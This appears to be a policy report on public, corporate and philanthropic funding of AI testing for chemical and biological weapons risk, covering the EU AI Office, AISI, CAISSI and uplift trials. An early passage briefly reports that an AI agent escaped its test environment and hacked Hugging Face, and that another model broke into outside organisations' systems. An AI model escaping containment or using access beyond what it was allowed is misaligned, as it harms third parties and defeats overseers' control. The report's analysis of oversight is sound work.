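The July regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an outside expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company. The Commission must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the company under evaluation, or with any other AI developer, over at least the previous 12 months. It doesn't have to reject an expert for having had such a contract. Companies can object to an expert they consider biased, and the Commission can end an appointment if it seriously doubts the expert's independence.

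This flexibility is probably right, because a strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. But the Commission should at least publish the experts' declarations of interest, as it does for its Scientific Panel. It is also unclear how far the rule applies to the consortium, which won its contract before the rule existed. The rule covers experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the consortium could do much of its other work, such as the workshops and briefings, without being appointed.

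### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office's first known inquiries concern computer security incidents, not weapons. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies.

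The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

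If the replies are also insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the models itself. The contractors for cyber-attacks and loss of control would be more useful in these two cases than FAR.AI's group. But a similar case could arise over CBRN risk. A company might argue in a long report that its model gives novices little help with biological weapons, and the office would need its own biologists and tests to contest that. Without them, it could punish a company for missing paperwork much more easily than for a wrong conclusion.

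The cases may also settle how early the AI Office can act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that companies use for research and development before putting them on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as its release and use.

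Timing matters for CBRN testing because models can pass a dangerous level of capability before anyone outside the company has measured it. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* makes this argument from the VCT, pointing out that public models had overtaken the virologists many months before the test could show it. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could not force a company to let it test a model for CBRN risks during development.

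## Public, company and philanthropic money compared

The European contract is one of six public programmes in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. This is how they compared in early December 2026:

| Programme | Payer | Sum and period | Who does the work | Access to models | Legal power over companies | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's chemical and biological team | UK government | No figure for the team; £66m for the whole institute in 2025–26 | Own staff, with Dstl | Voluntary, sometimes before release | None | Scores and trends, without model names |
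| Homeland security review and National Academies study | US departments of Homeland Security and Defense | No figure, 2023–2025 | Agency staff and a committee of outside experts | No known testing of models | Companies had to report test results until January 2025 | Both reports, but not the separate nuclear one |
| CAISSI | US Commerce Department | Up to $3m over five years for outside tests; up to $10m for the whole centre in fiscal 2026 | Own staff and five contractors | Voluntary, or by download for open models | None | Mainly reports on Chinese models |
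| Nuclear agency's work with Anthropic | The agency and Anthropic | No figure, from April 2024 | Agency red-teamers and Anthropic's staff | Claude on classified servers, by agreement | None over the model | Classifier scores, but no red-team results |
| Los Alamos pilot | The laboratory's research funds | No figure, 2024–2025 | Laboratory scientists, with advice from OpenAI | ChatGPT, from OpenAI | None | A paper with each participant's results |
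| European CBRN lot | EU's Digital Europe Programme | Up to €1.8m over three years | Six organisations led by FAR.AI | The AI Office can demand any access that employees have | Evaluations and fines | No results yet |

Only two of the six programmes, CAISSI's and the European Commission's, have a publicly available funding figure for CBRN work alone, and both figures are upper limits.

Most of the published work is about biology, with less on chemistry and very little on radiological or nuclear weapons. All six programmes needed help from AI companies or outside specialists.

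Public bodies differ most in their legal power and openness, and those with more power are not necessarily more open. The European Commission has the strongest powers but has published no CBRN results, while Los Alamos, which had no legal power, published the outcome for every participant.

The nuclear agency and Los Alamos each worked with only one company, so their results can't show whether a competitor's model is more dangerous. AISI, CAISSI and the Commission's contractors can compare models from different companies.

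### The sums per year

| Money | Arithmetic | Per year | For CBRN work only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025–26 | £66m ÷ 1 | £66m | No |
| AISI, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240m ÷ 4 | £60m | No |
| CAISSI, fiscal 2026 | $10m ÷ 1 | up to $10m | No |
| CAISSI's five contractors | $3m ÷ 5 | up to $0.6m | Yes (chemical and biological) |
| European CBRN lot | €1.8m ÷ 3 | up to €0.6m | Yes |

The AISI figures come from the research plans of its parent department, DSIT. They cover everything the institute does, so the hundredfold difference between them and the European lot overstates the difference in spending on CBRN testing. Still, AISI probably spends the most on this work. Even 2% of its £60 million would be £1.2 million a year, more than the European consortium and CAISSI's contractors could receive combined.

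The one known order to CAISSI's contractors is worth only a little over half of the average for a single year.

The Associated Press comparison, carried by ABC News, is accurate. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) converts £600 million to $800 million. At that rate, AISI's £60 million is $80 million, and CAISSI's $10 million is one-eighth of that. Using the £66 million figure for 2025–26 instead gives about one-ninth.

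The gap is likely to grow. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It is unclear how many years the money covers, but if AISI spent it evenly over the three financial years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, its budget would rise to about £100 million ($133 million) a year, about 13 times CAISSI's current budget. It is also unclear how much of the increase will go to the chemical and biological team. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package mainly to worries about cyber-attacks.

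The same announcement included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £65 million is for monitoring diseases and developing medical countermeasures, and £100 million is for a new independent non-profit, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab's first tasks as detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. Most of the initiative is not CBRN testing. The work is worth funding, but ministers won't learn from it how much a chatbot helps an attacker.

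### Trials that companies run

AI companies and other private funders have paid for the largest human trials with published numbers, including Amazon's planning trial and the Active Site trial.

Few companies had run such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) checked seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and listed a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

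Anthropic has since tested people with much more training. In a trial reported in April 2026, it recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. Six people used only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had the newer Claude Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

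The protocols from the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 in the Opus 4.6 group, and were significantly better than those from the internet-only group. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 as notable.

Mythos Preview clearly improved the protocols, though judged on paper, every one would still have failed. Twelve people are too few to show that success is rare. If each biologist had a 22% chance of writing a complete protocol, a group of twelve would produce none about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

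The comparison between models is also unreliable. In an earlier trial, ten biologists using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. They had four days instead of three, so the difference may be due to the extra time or to chance.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task on its own, as an agent. Over five attempts it averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. The novices in the computer-based biology study also tended to do worse than the models they consulted, but this result is more surprising for people with PhDs.

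This kind of trial is cheap. The 28 participants could have worked at most 16 hours each, or 448 hours in total. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, their time would cost about $67,000, excluding graders and staff. That is 2% of the ceiling that CAISSI's contractors share. A government institute could easily afford several such trials a year, but it would have more trouble getting a company's newest model with the safeguards off. Anthropic's staff can use their own company's model that way whenever they like.

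Anthropic's next exercise, reported in June 2026, tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could replace rare expertise. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease with the model's help. Three were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

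With six teams, that could easily be luck. If specialists and generalists were equally likely to do well, generalists would take both of the top places in one exercise out of five (3/6 × 2/5). There were also no teams without AI, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

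The time saved is harder to dismiss. Graders of the June exercise estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. At eight hours a day, that is 580 hours, about 18 times the 32 hours worked by two people at 16 hours each. Even if the graders overestimated by a factor of three, the effect would be large. The exercise also tested trained people, whom the public programmes have hardly tested.

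Companies choose what to test, set their own thresholds and decide what to publish. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, urged Anthropic to run larger trials with people, develop new tests with third parties and have independent groups assess the risk.

Small panels of experts are another weakness, because a company could reach a different conclusion by inviting a different expert. Two of the chemists who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4.

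### Philanthropic money

The best-known foundation in this field is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Some of its grants for testing AI models are small. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) describes a $37,000 grant to measure how experts perform on SecureBio's virology test. It isn't clear whether the grant paid for the original measurement, which found an expert average of 22.1%, or for a later study. But Anthropic treats a model's virology knowledge as notable if it reaches that score, so a small grant of this kind can influence how a multibillion-dollar company judges its products.

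The total is easy to overstate because some grants pay partly or entirely for other work. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists $3.43 million for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for signs of new pathogens in sewage and other samples. That grant is 93 times as large as the one for the virology test and has nothing to do with testing AI. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND, an American research organisation, has run its own red-team study of AI and biological attacks, but much of the grant went on policy research and training.

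Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for *ABC-Bench*, SecureBio's test of models working as agents. The size of their grants does not appear to be public, but part of the cost can be estimated. SecureBio paid biologists $200 for each task they finished. Its human averages are based on 34 submissions, so the biologists earned about $6,800 for 175 hours of work, or about $39 an hour.

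That is a low price for a human baseline, but the baseline may be weak. People with a PhD in biology and two years of programming experience can usually earn more, and the experts' pay didn't depend on their scores. SecureBio itself suspects they would have done better with early feedback. The finding that models beat the experts would be more convincing if the experts had had a stronger incentive to do well.

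The AI Safety Fund combines money from AI companies and foundations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a SecureBio project on testing AI agents and one by the British company Faculty AI on automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks. FAR.AI and Nemesys Insights also received grants, though apparently not for CBRN work.

Foundations can be quicker and less formal than governments. When Coefficient Giving asked for biosecurity proposals in spring 2026, including work on risks from AI, applicants began with a form of at most 500 words, a far simpler start than CAISSI's tender. But a foundation can't order a company to hand over a model, and it can stop funding a subject without having to explain why to voters.

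### The same few contractors

Many of these payers end up hiring the same people:

| Organisation | Work for governments | Work for AI companies | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | CAISSI, European Commission | Tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Open Philanthropy, Sentinel Bio, Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI Safety Fund |
| Deloitte | CAISSI | Grading, red-teaming and test-building for Anthropic | None known |
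| Frontier Design Group | CAISSI | Crop disease exercises for Anthropic | None known |
| Signature Science | CAISSI | Test-building for Anthropic | None known |
| Nemesys Insights | European Commission | Amazon's planning trial | AI Safety Fund |
| FAR.AI | European Commission | Not compared here | AI Safety Fund |
| Battelle | CAISSI, US defence department | None known | None known |

Four of CAISSI's five contractors have therefore worked on tests of Anthropic's models. This was partly deliberate. The centre said in the American tender, reproduced by SAM Daily (2025), that it wanted to coordinate closely with people already developing such tests.

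The fifth contractor, Battelle, has a different main customer, the US defence department. Battelle (2026) announced a contract worth up to $93.3 million to help the department reduce biological threats abroad. That is 31 times the ceiling shared by all five CAISSI contractors, so CAISSI is unlikely to be any contractor's most important client.

A contractor has a conflict of interest when it evaluates a company that also hires it, and may treat that company too leniently. Funding could also bias research towards exaggerating the danger, because contractors get more work if people believe the danger is serious, and some foundations fund this research because they already believe it is. Companies may not always want low scores either, since a frightening result also advertises a powerful model. It is hard to say which pressure is strongest, and there is no public evidence that any of them has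 changed a result.

Results that look independent may come from the same source. If a company, a regulator and a foundation all cite SecureBio's virology test, they are relying on one piece of evidence.

Shared cut-offs can also mislead. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped Anthropic build two long virology tasks, on which a score above 0.80 counts as notable. On one of them, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 0.77. Anthropic attributed the drop to Mythos 5 writing shorter answers and skipping small steps that earned marks, and did not treat it as a real loss of ability. A regulator that used the same task and cut-off without reading the answers would conclude that the newer model was safer.

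Anthropic also plans to stop using one of SecureBio's tests, which involves designing DNA, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory. A version of that test is part of ABC-Bench, which SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* offers to policymakers as well as AI developers. A government should probably ask about those doubts before adopting ABC-Bench, and bear in mind that Anthropic has its own interest in which tests stay in use.

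The overlap extends to the trials meant to check the benchmarks. Sentinel Bio funded both ABC-Bench and the Active Site trial, and Alex Kleinman of Active Site co-wrote both papers. This isn't improper in such a small field, but it would be better if someone unconnected with a benchmark also tested whether its scores predict what people can do in a laboratory.

Governments can have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million, mostly in credits for using their models. That is twice the government's contribution and more than three years of AISI's planned budget, though the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value. AISI is a separate body and the lab is meant to be independent, so the gift need not influence AISI's testers. But it might influence ministers if AISI found something that called for action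 against either company.

### Institutes in other countries

Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Australia have all set up or announced AI safety institutes. There seems to be very little public evidence that any of them has tested models for CBRN risks, and none appears to have published a human trial on them. Most belong to an international network with AISI and CAISI, but the network's published joint tests have covered subjects such as how models behave in different languages and how agents handle fraud and cyber-attacks. The institutes may be doing classified work, or relying on British and American results.

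China has published somewhat more. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released a risk analysis of Chinese and foreign models that included biological and chemical tests. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in its middle category of risk, and it called for more detailed threat models before firmer conclusions were drawn.

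## Should governments fund this testing?

Hardly anyone in this debate wants governments to stay out of CBRN testing altogether. People disagree about how much of it governments should do themselves, who should pay, and what should happen when a test finds a danger. OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISSI more money but no power to block a release. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), an August report from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes making CAISSI a regulator that can require tests and fine companies. Its lead author, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, was Biden's homeland security adviser.

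### What only governments know

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal law, argues that no private firm can match the US government's classified intelligence, CBRN defence experts and secure computers. It calls for the agencies that have these to make staff and data available to CAISSI immediately.

The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, because a company cannot legally learn the right answers. In biology, much of the science is public, but intelligence agencies know more about who might misuse it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment as evidence that sophisticated actors of this kind exist. Without information about who might misuse the science, testers can't know whether to recruit amateurs or trained scientists for a trial.

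Governments should share what they know with AI developers, as the US National Nuclear Security Administration did with Anthropic. This costs less than running all the tests themselves. Public funding is hard to avoid when the answers to the test questions are secret, but in most chemical and biological testing they aren't.

Companies also know things that governments don't, because they can see what people ask their models.

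### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic believed no other firm had published evidence of this kind.

| The user's work | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
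|---|---|---|
| Research on altering a mosquito-borne virus, planned at a military institute | Later helped edit the research papers | Blocked the grant application |
| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped for weeks with planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Research on how a family of viruses evades the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
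| A catalogue of animal venoms, and software to design new molecules from them | Helped build both | Mostly did not block it |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

All five users had got around Anthropic's ban on customers in certain countries. In the first case, dozens of researchers were using a platform that hid their locations. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

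The cases do not show that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats". All the work had possible peaceful uses, and the venom project had an explicit medical goal.

The cases also don't measure uplift, because nobody knows how far the same scientists would have got without Claude. In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimated that the model gave mainly clerical help. The grant application written in an hour is better evidence that Claude saved time, but only on writing an application.

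These examples also can't show how common such work is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not publish how many of the rest were worrying.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, partly to protect the scientists. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official, who responded that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons and that their researchers must not get access to such models. Anthropic's cases don't establish that these countries are developing such weapons, though Weber may be right that they are.

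Still, the cases should affect what governments test. All five users appear to have been trained scientists, whereas the public trials have mostly tested novices. In the first case, one company's safeguards did little good once the users could turn to a competitor. Somebody has to test all the models, and no AI company can test its rivals' models without their permission.

### Whether companies can judge their own products

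The think tank CNAS (2025) calls AI risk management "A Public Problem in Private Hands". Sherwood-Randall and colleagues object that American AI companies decide for themselves whether they have kept their safety promises. No outside auditor has to confirm that a model is below a danger threshold, and a company that weakens its promises faces no penalty. They point out that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without publishing a safety report, and that Anthropic's February 2026 policy replaced commitments to pause with reporting and plans for reducing risk.

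Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wants independent evaluators to red-team models before release. Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that people drew the wrong lessons from Anthropic's cases. Some concluded that AI had made biological weapons frighteningly easy to get, and others that the safeguards had worked. Panjabi would rather know what the AI could and could not help each person do. Anthropic answered this question in some detail for the bird flu researcher, but it was assessing its own model.

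In October 2026 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for independent assessments and for oversight by company boards. According to Panjabi, the accord leaves the companies largely free to choose their safeguards and to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

In their partial defence, the companies publish unflattering results and pay outside specialists to test their models. Anthropic did not have to disclose the five cases, and a company that wanted only to look safe would probably have kept quiet. But voluntary disclosure helps least with the companies that worry regulators most. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an Epoch AI review of about 370 specialised biology models, in which fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications described any safeguards.

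Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for a government review to replace voluntary consultations. ABC News compares AI with cars, for which American officials run their own crash tests, publish the results and set standards.

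Drug companies run and pay for most of their own trials, and regulators check the data. A regulator therefore doesn't have to do all the testing, but it needs staff who can spot a bad trial and order a better one. The European AI Office has the legal power to do this for AI, while CAISSI doesn't.

### Tests as a public good

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also argue that markets provide too little of some things that benefit everyone, including public health and security. A company that invests in biosecurity bears costs that its competitors avoid.

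Suppose a good private set of biology questions costs $1 million to write and would save each of five AI companies $400,000. Together they would save $2 million, so someone should write it. But any company that paid for it alone would lose $600,000, and each would rather wait for another to pay.

Companies can solve this problem by pooling their money, as they did when the Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the largest wet-lab trial. So the public-good argument doesn't prove that taxpayers must fund every benchmark.

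The point that companies don't bear most of the harm is harder to answer. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues contrast biology with computer security, where firms pay for protection partly because they are the victims of attacks. The victims of a biological attack would be the public, so even if all the AI companies merged into one, it would have too little reason to look for this danger.

There is also a practical case for public tests, because a university group that releases a biology model may have no budget or staff for security testing. Once the questions for a standard test have been written, a government could run it on such a model at little extra cost.

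### Political control

A government that pays for a test can also hide the result, as happened when CAISSI halted publication. ABC News quoted Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, as hoping that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" will make policy.

A government tester that doesn't disclose its findings may be worse than no tester, because people assume that an official body would warn them. A company can truthfully announce that the government tested its model, and the public may take this as approval even if the results were alarming.

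Critics of the White House's role mostly want a stronger, better-protected centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI to lead national work on AI safety and test for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI suggests that CAISSI's director report directly to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. That would raise the centre's status but do little to protect its findings, since the president can dismiss cabinet members at any time. OpenAI's other suggestion, requiring developers to publish CAISSI's findings and explain how they responded, would protect the findings better because officials couldn't hide a result by keeping it off a government website.

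Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want other testers to be able to reproduce the centre's biological evaluations. They also want the centre to collect reports of safety incidents and send Congress anonymous summaries. These measures would help, though classified results would remain hard to check.

A law could set a deadline for publishing a short summary of each test and require officials to explain any delay. A second tester in another country would make results even harder to suppress. The risk of political control is a good reason not to depend on one government, but a weaker reason to leave the work to companies, because they can also keep quiet about bad results.

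### Who should pay

If CAISSI tests a model for free, taxpayers pay for testing that the developer would otherwise have to buy or do itself. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that companies whose products create new risks "should bear some responsibility" for managing them, though they do not propose a fee for testing. Many countries apply the same principle to pollution.

OpenAI's lobbying strengthens the complaint. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to spend more on testing but not to require companies to get approval before releasing a model, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. A cynic could say he was asking for free expert advice that OpenAI could ignore.

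OpenAI's plan includes compulsory tests for the most capable models, once CAISSI has enough experts and equipment. But the centre could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, a company could release its model without penalty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the plan from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the centre's capacity. Congress could weaken the rule without repealing it by cutting the centre's budget.

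OpenAI has since changed its position slightly. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the company asked for compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. These would test whether a model behaves as intended, not whether it could help someone make a weapon.

One advantage of public money is that a tester that doesn't depend on AI companies for its income may be more willing to upset them. A compulsory levy on the companies, paid to the government, would provide most of the same independence, because the companies couldn't move their money to another tester.

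### Whether the tests measure real danger

War on the Rocks (2026) correctly treats o3's high virology score as a measured ability, not a projection. But the test covers only troubleshooting on paper, and novices who used similar models in a wet lab mostly failed. Anthropic concedes that evaluations can't show whether anyone would use a model's abilities to develop a weapon.

Expert opinion is inconclusive. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts reported by Bettelheim and Owens, 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. But Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on the subject, thinks that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Both views could be right, and officials can't get a usable number from either.

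Panjabi proposes deciding in advance which evidence should lead to which action. One kind of evidence would be someone without advanced training using AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert. Another would be proof that AI had greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. Panjabi would respond to such proof by, for example, expanding screening by DNA suppliers and remote laboratories.

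A wet-lab trial could detect either sign, which a question-and-answer benchmark can't do. If current tests measure the wrong thing, governments should fund fewer benchmarks and more trials. But better tests will be of little use to a government that hasn't decided how to act on the results.

### Information hazards and the Biological Weapons Convention

Good test questions and marked answers could help an attacker, and each organisation that keeps a copy adds to the risk of a leak. If each organisation had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among ten organisations would be almost 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

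Anthropic's report shows how hard it is to decide what to reveal. The company wrote that it was withholding the names of the specific biological agents involved, but it named a virus or a family of viruses in three of the five cases. Those names are probably harmless, since scientists regularly publish research on the same viruses.

Public funding could increase the hazard by paying more contractors to write dangerous questions, but it could also reduce it, because governments have secure buildings and staff with clearances. The safest arrangement is probably to keep the questions in one place and test the models there, as the nuclear agency did with Claude, so that the same test doesn't have to be sent to multiple companies.

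Secret testing also carries a diplomatic risk. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It allows work with biological agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, in quantities that those purposes justify. Measuring whether a chatbot helps people with a harmless laboratory task clearly falls within that exception.

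Other countries may not be able to see what the testers are doing. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that the convention has no inspectors, no verification system and no authority to enforce it. A secret study of where AI helps most with making a weapon would help with defence, but also with planning an attack. A rival government could suspect that the study was meant for an attack and expand its own programme.

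Countries have a historical reason to distrust promises that research is defensive. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran despite having joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them its real purpose.

No government appears to have publicly accused another of breaking the convention by testing AI models, so this objection is still mostly hypothetical. It would become more serious if governments moved from testing novices on harmless tasks to testing skilled biologists on new agents. They could reduce suspicion by publishing the purpose and general design of each study and by inviting foreign scientists to observe.

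Panjabi reports that Anthropic's chief executive urged the UN Security Council in autumn 2026 to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids countries to make such weapons by any method. A new ban might strengthen the norm against them, but it would share the convention's weakness if it also lacked inspections.

### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

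The most practical objection to public testing is that other defences would work whether or not AI adds to the danger. Witnesses described two of them at a House hearing on AI and biology in December 2025, excerpted in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025). Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said Congress could require screening of synthetic DNA orders nationwide. Matt McKnight described taking samples at places such as airports and using AI to judge whether the DNA in them came from an engineered organism.

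McKnight helps build such detection systems and so has an interest in their success. But, tellingly, none of the exchanges the committee chose to publish were about testing AI models.

Screening still has a large gap because the November 2026 policy applies only to people who receive federal research money. Extending it to every buyer would probably take a law. Panjabi wrote in October that a Senate bill on the subject had not moved since January. Passing it would cost the government little, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the delay.

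*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) summarises RAND's report, which recommends nine measures, including controls on sensitive data and on the materials needed for a weapon. The RAND researchers also treat good public health as a deterrent, since an attacker gains less if a country can quickly contain an outbreak. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, which is separate from Sherwood-Randall's paper, calls for universal DNA screening, better monitoring of sewage and air, and more capacity to make vaccines.

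Testing can help a government choose between defences such as DNA screening, detection and response, though it can't stop an outbreak itself. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think DNA screening may work against less sophisticated attackers but that states can get around it. Detection and response would reduce the harm from both kinds of attacker. The right balance between screening and the other defences therefore depends partly on how much AI helps amateurs.

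An invented example shows what that information might be worth. Suppose a government has enough money for one new defence, and these are the harms each would prevent:

| Defence | If AI makes amateurs dangerous | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | $300 million | $50 million |
| Disease detection | $200 million | $200 million |

If both situations are equally likely, screening prevents $175 million of harm on average and detection prevents $200 million, so the government should choose detection. A perfect test would let it choose screening when amateurs are dangerous and detection when they aren't. The average harm prevented would rise to $250 million, so the test would be worth up to $50 million.

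Real tests make mistakes. If a test gives the right answer with probability *q* in either situation, and it indicates that amateurs are dangerous, screening prevents on average

300*q* + 50(1 − *q*)

million dollars of harm. That beats detection only if *q* is above 0.6. At that point the test starts to be worth paying for, and its value rises quickly with accuracy:

| How often the test is right | Value of the test |
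|---|---|
| 60% or less | Nothing |
| 70% | $12.5 million |
| 80% | $25 million |
| 100% | $50 million |

A trial that costs $2 million and is right 70% of the time is well worth the money here, but a test that is right only 60% of the time is a waste of money even if it is cheap. The trial would also be worthless if ministers would choose detection regardless of the result.

Governments can fund both AI testing and other defences. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends investment in model evaluation alongside disease surveillance, treatments and tracing the source of an attack. Known public spending on CBRN testing is so small that cancelling it would free little money for a vaccine programme. Competition for funds is a stronger objection to a very large expansion of testing than to the current programmes.

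### Between full public funding and none

The Congressional Research Service lists voluntary standards, industry frameworks, existing regulations and new laws among the ways Congress could manage biological risks from AI. Several arrangements would split the work or the cost between governments and companies:

| Arrangement | Who runs the tests | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers | Government | Companies | Foreign developers may escape it |
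| Licensed auditors | Private firms | Usually companies | Auditors may want to please their clients |
| Required company tests with public checks | Companies, then government | Both | Officials may not notice what a company left out |
| Shared international tests | Several governments | Several governments | Secrets are hard to share |

A levy on AI developers would most directly address the complaint about subsidies. American drug companies already pay fees that help fund the review of their medicines. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. If they split CAISI's $10 million budget equally, each would pay about $2 million. Even a $100 million budget would cost each about $20 million, or 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

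The government should charge developers a levy based on their revenue or the computing power they use, because a fee for each test would give them a reason to avoid tests. It should collect the levy through the treasury, so that the testers don't negotiate with the companies they assess. The levy would not cover foreign developers that give their models away, although CAISI has published more about those models than any others.

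The second Belfer paper mainly proposes using licensed private auditors. Government would define the safety outcomes, and competing firms would check whether each model met them. OpenAI supports a similar system, in which CAISSI would certify private assessors and could give them grants. This would let experts work outside the government's pay scales and hiring rules.

But most of the firms that could do CBRN work already sell services to AI companies. If a company can choose its auditor, the auditor that asks the fewest difficult questions may win the most business. It would be safer for the government to assign auditors and pay them from a levy. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, because there are only about five companies to assess, direct government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new auditing industry.

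Sherwood-Randall and colleagues prefer to require companies to do the testing and have the government check it. Companies would have to test models above certain thresholds for chemical and biological misuse before release, keep the records, and test again after major updates. CAISSI would set the rules, audit the evaluations and run some of its own. The rules would also cover smaller models trained on biological data, as Biden's 2023 executive order did.

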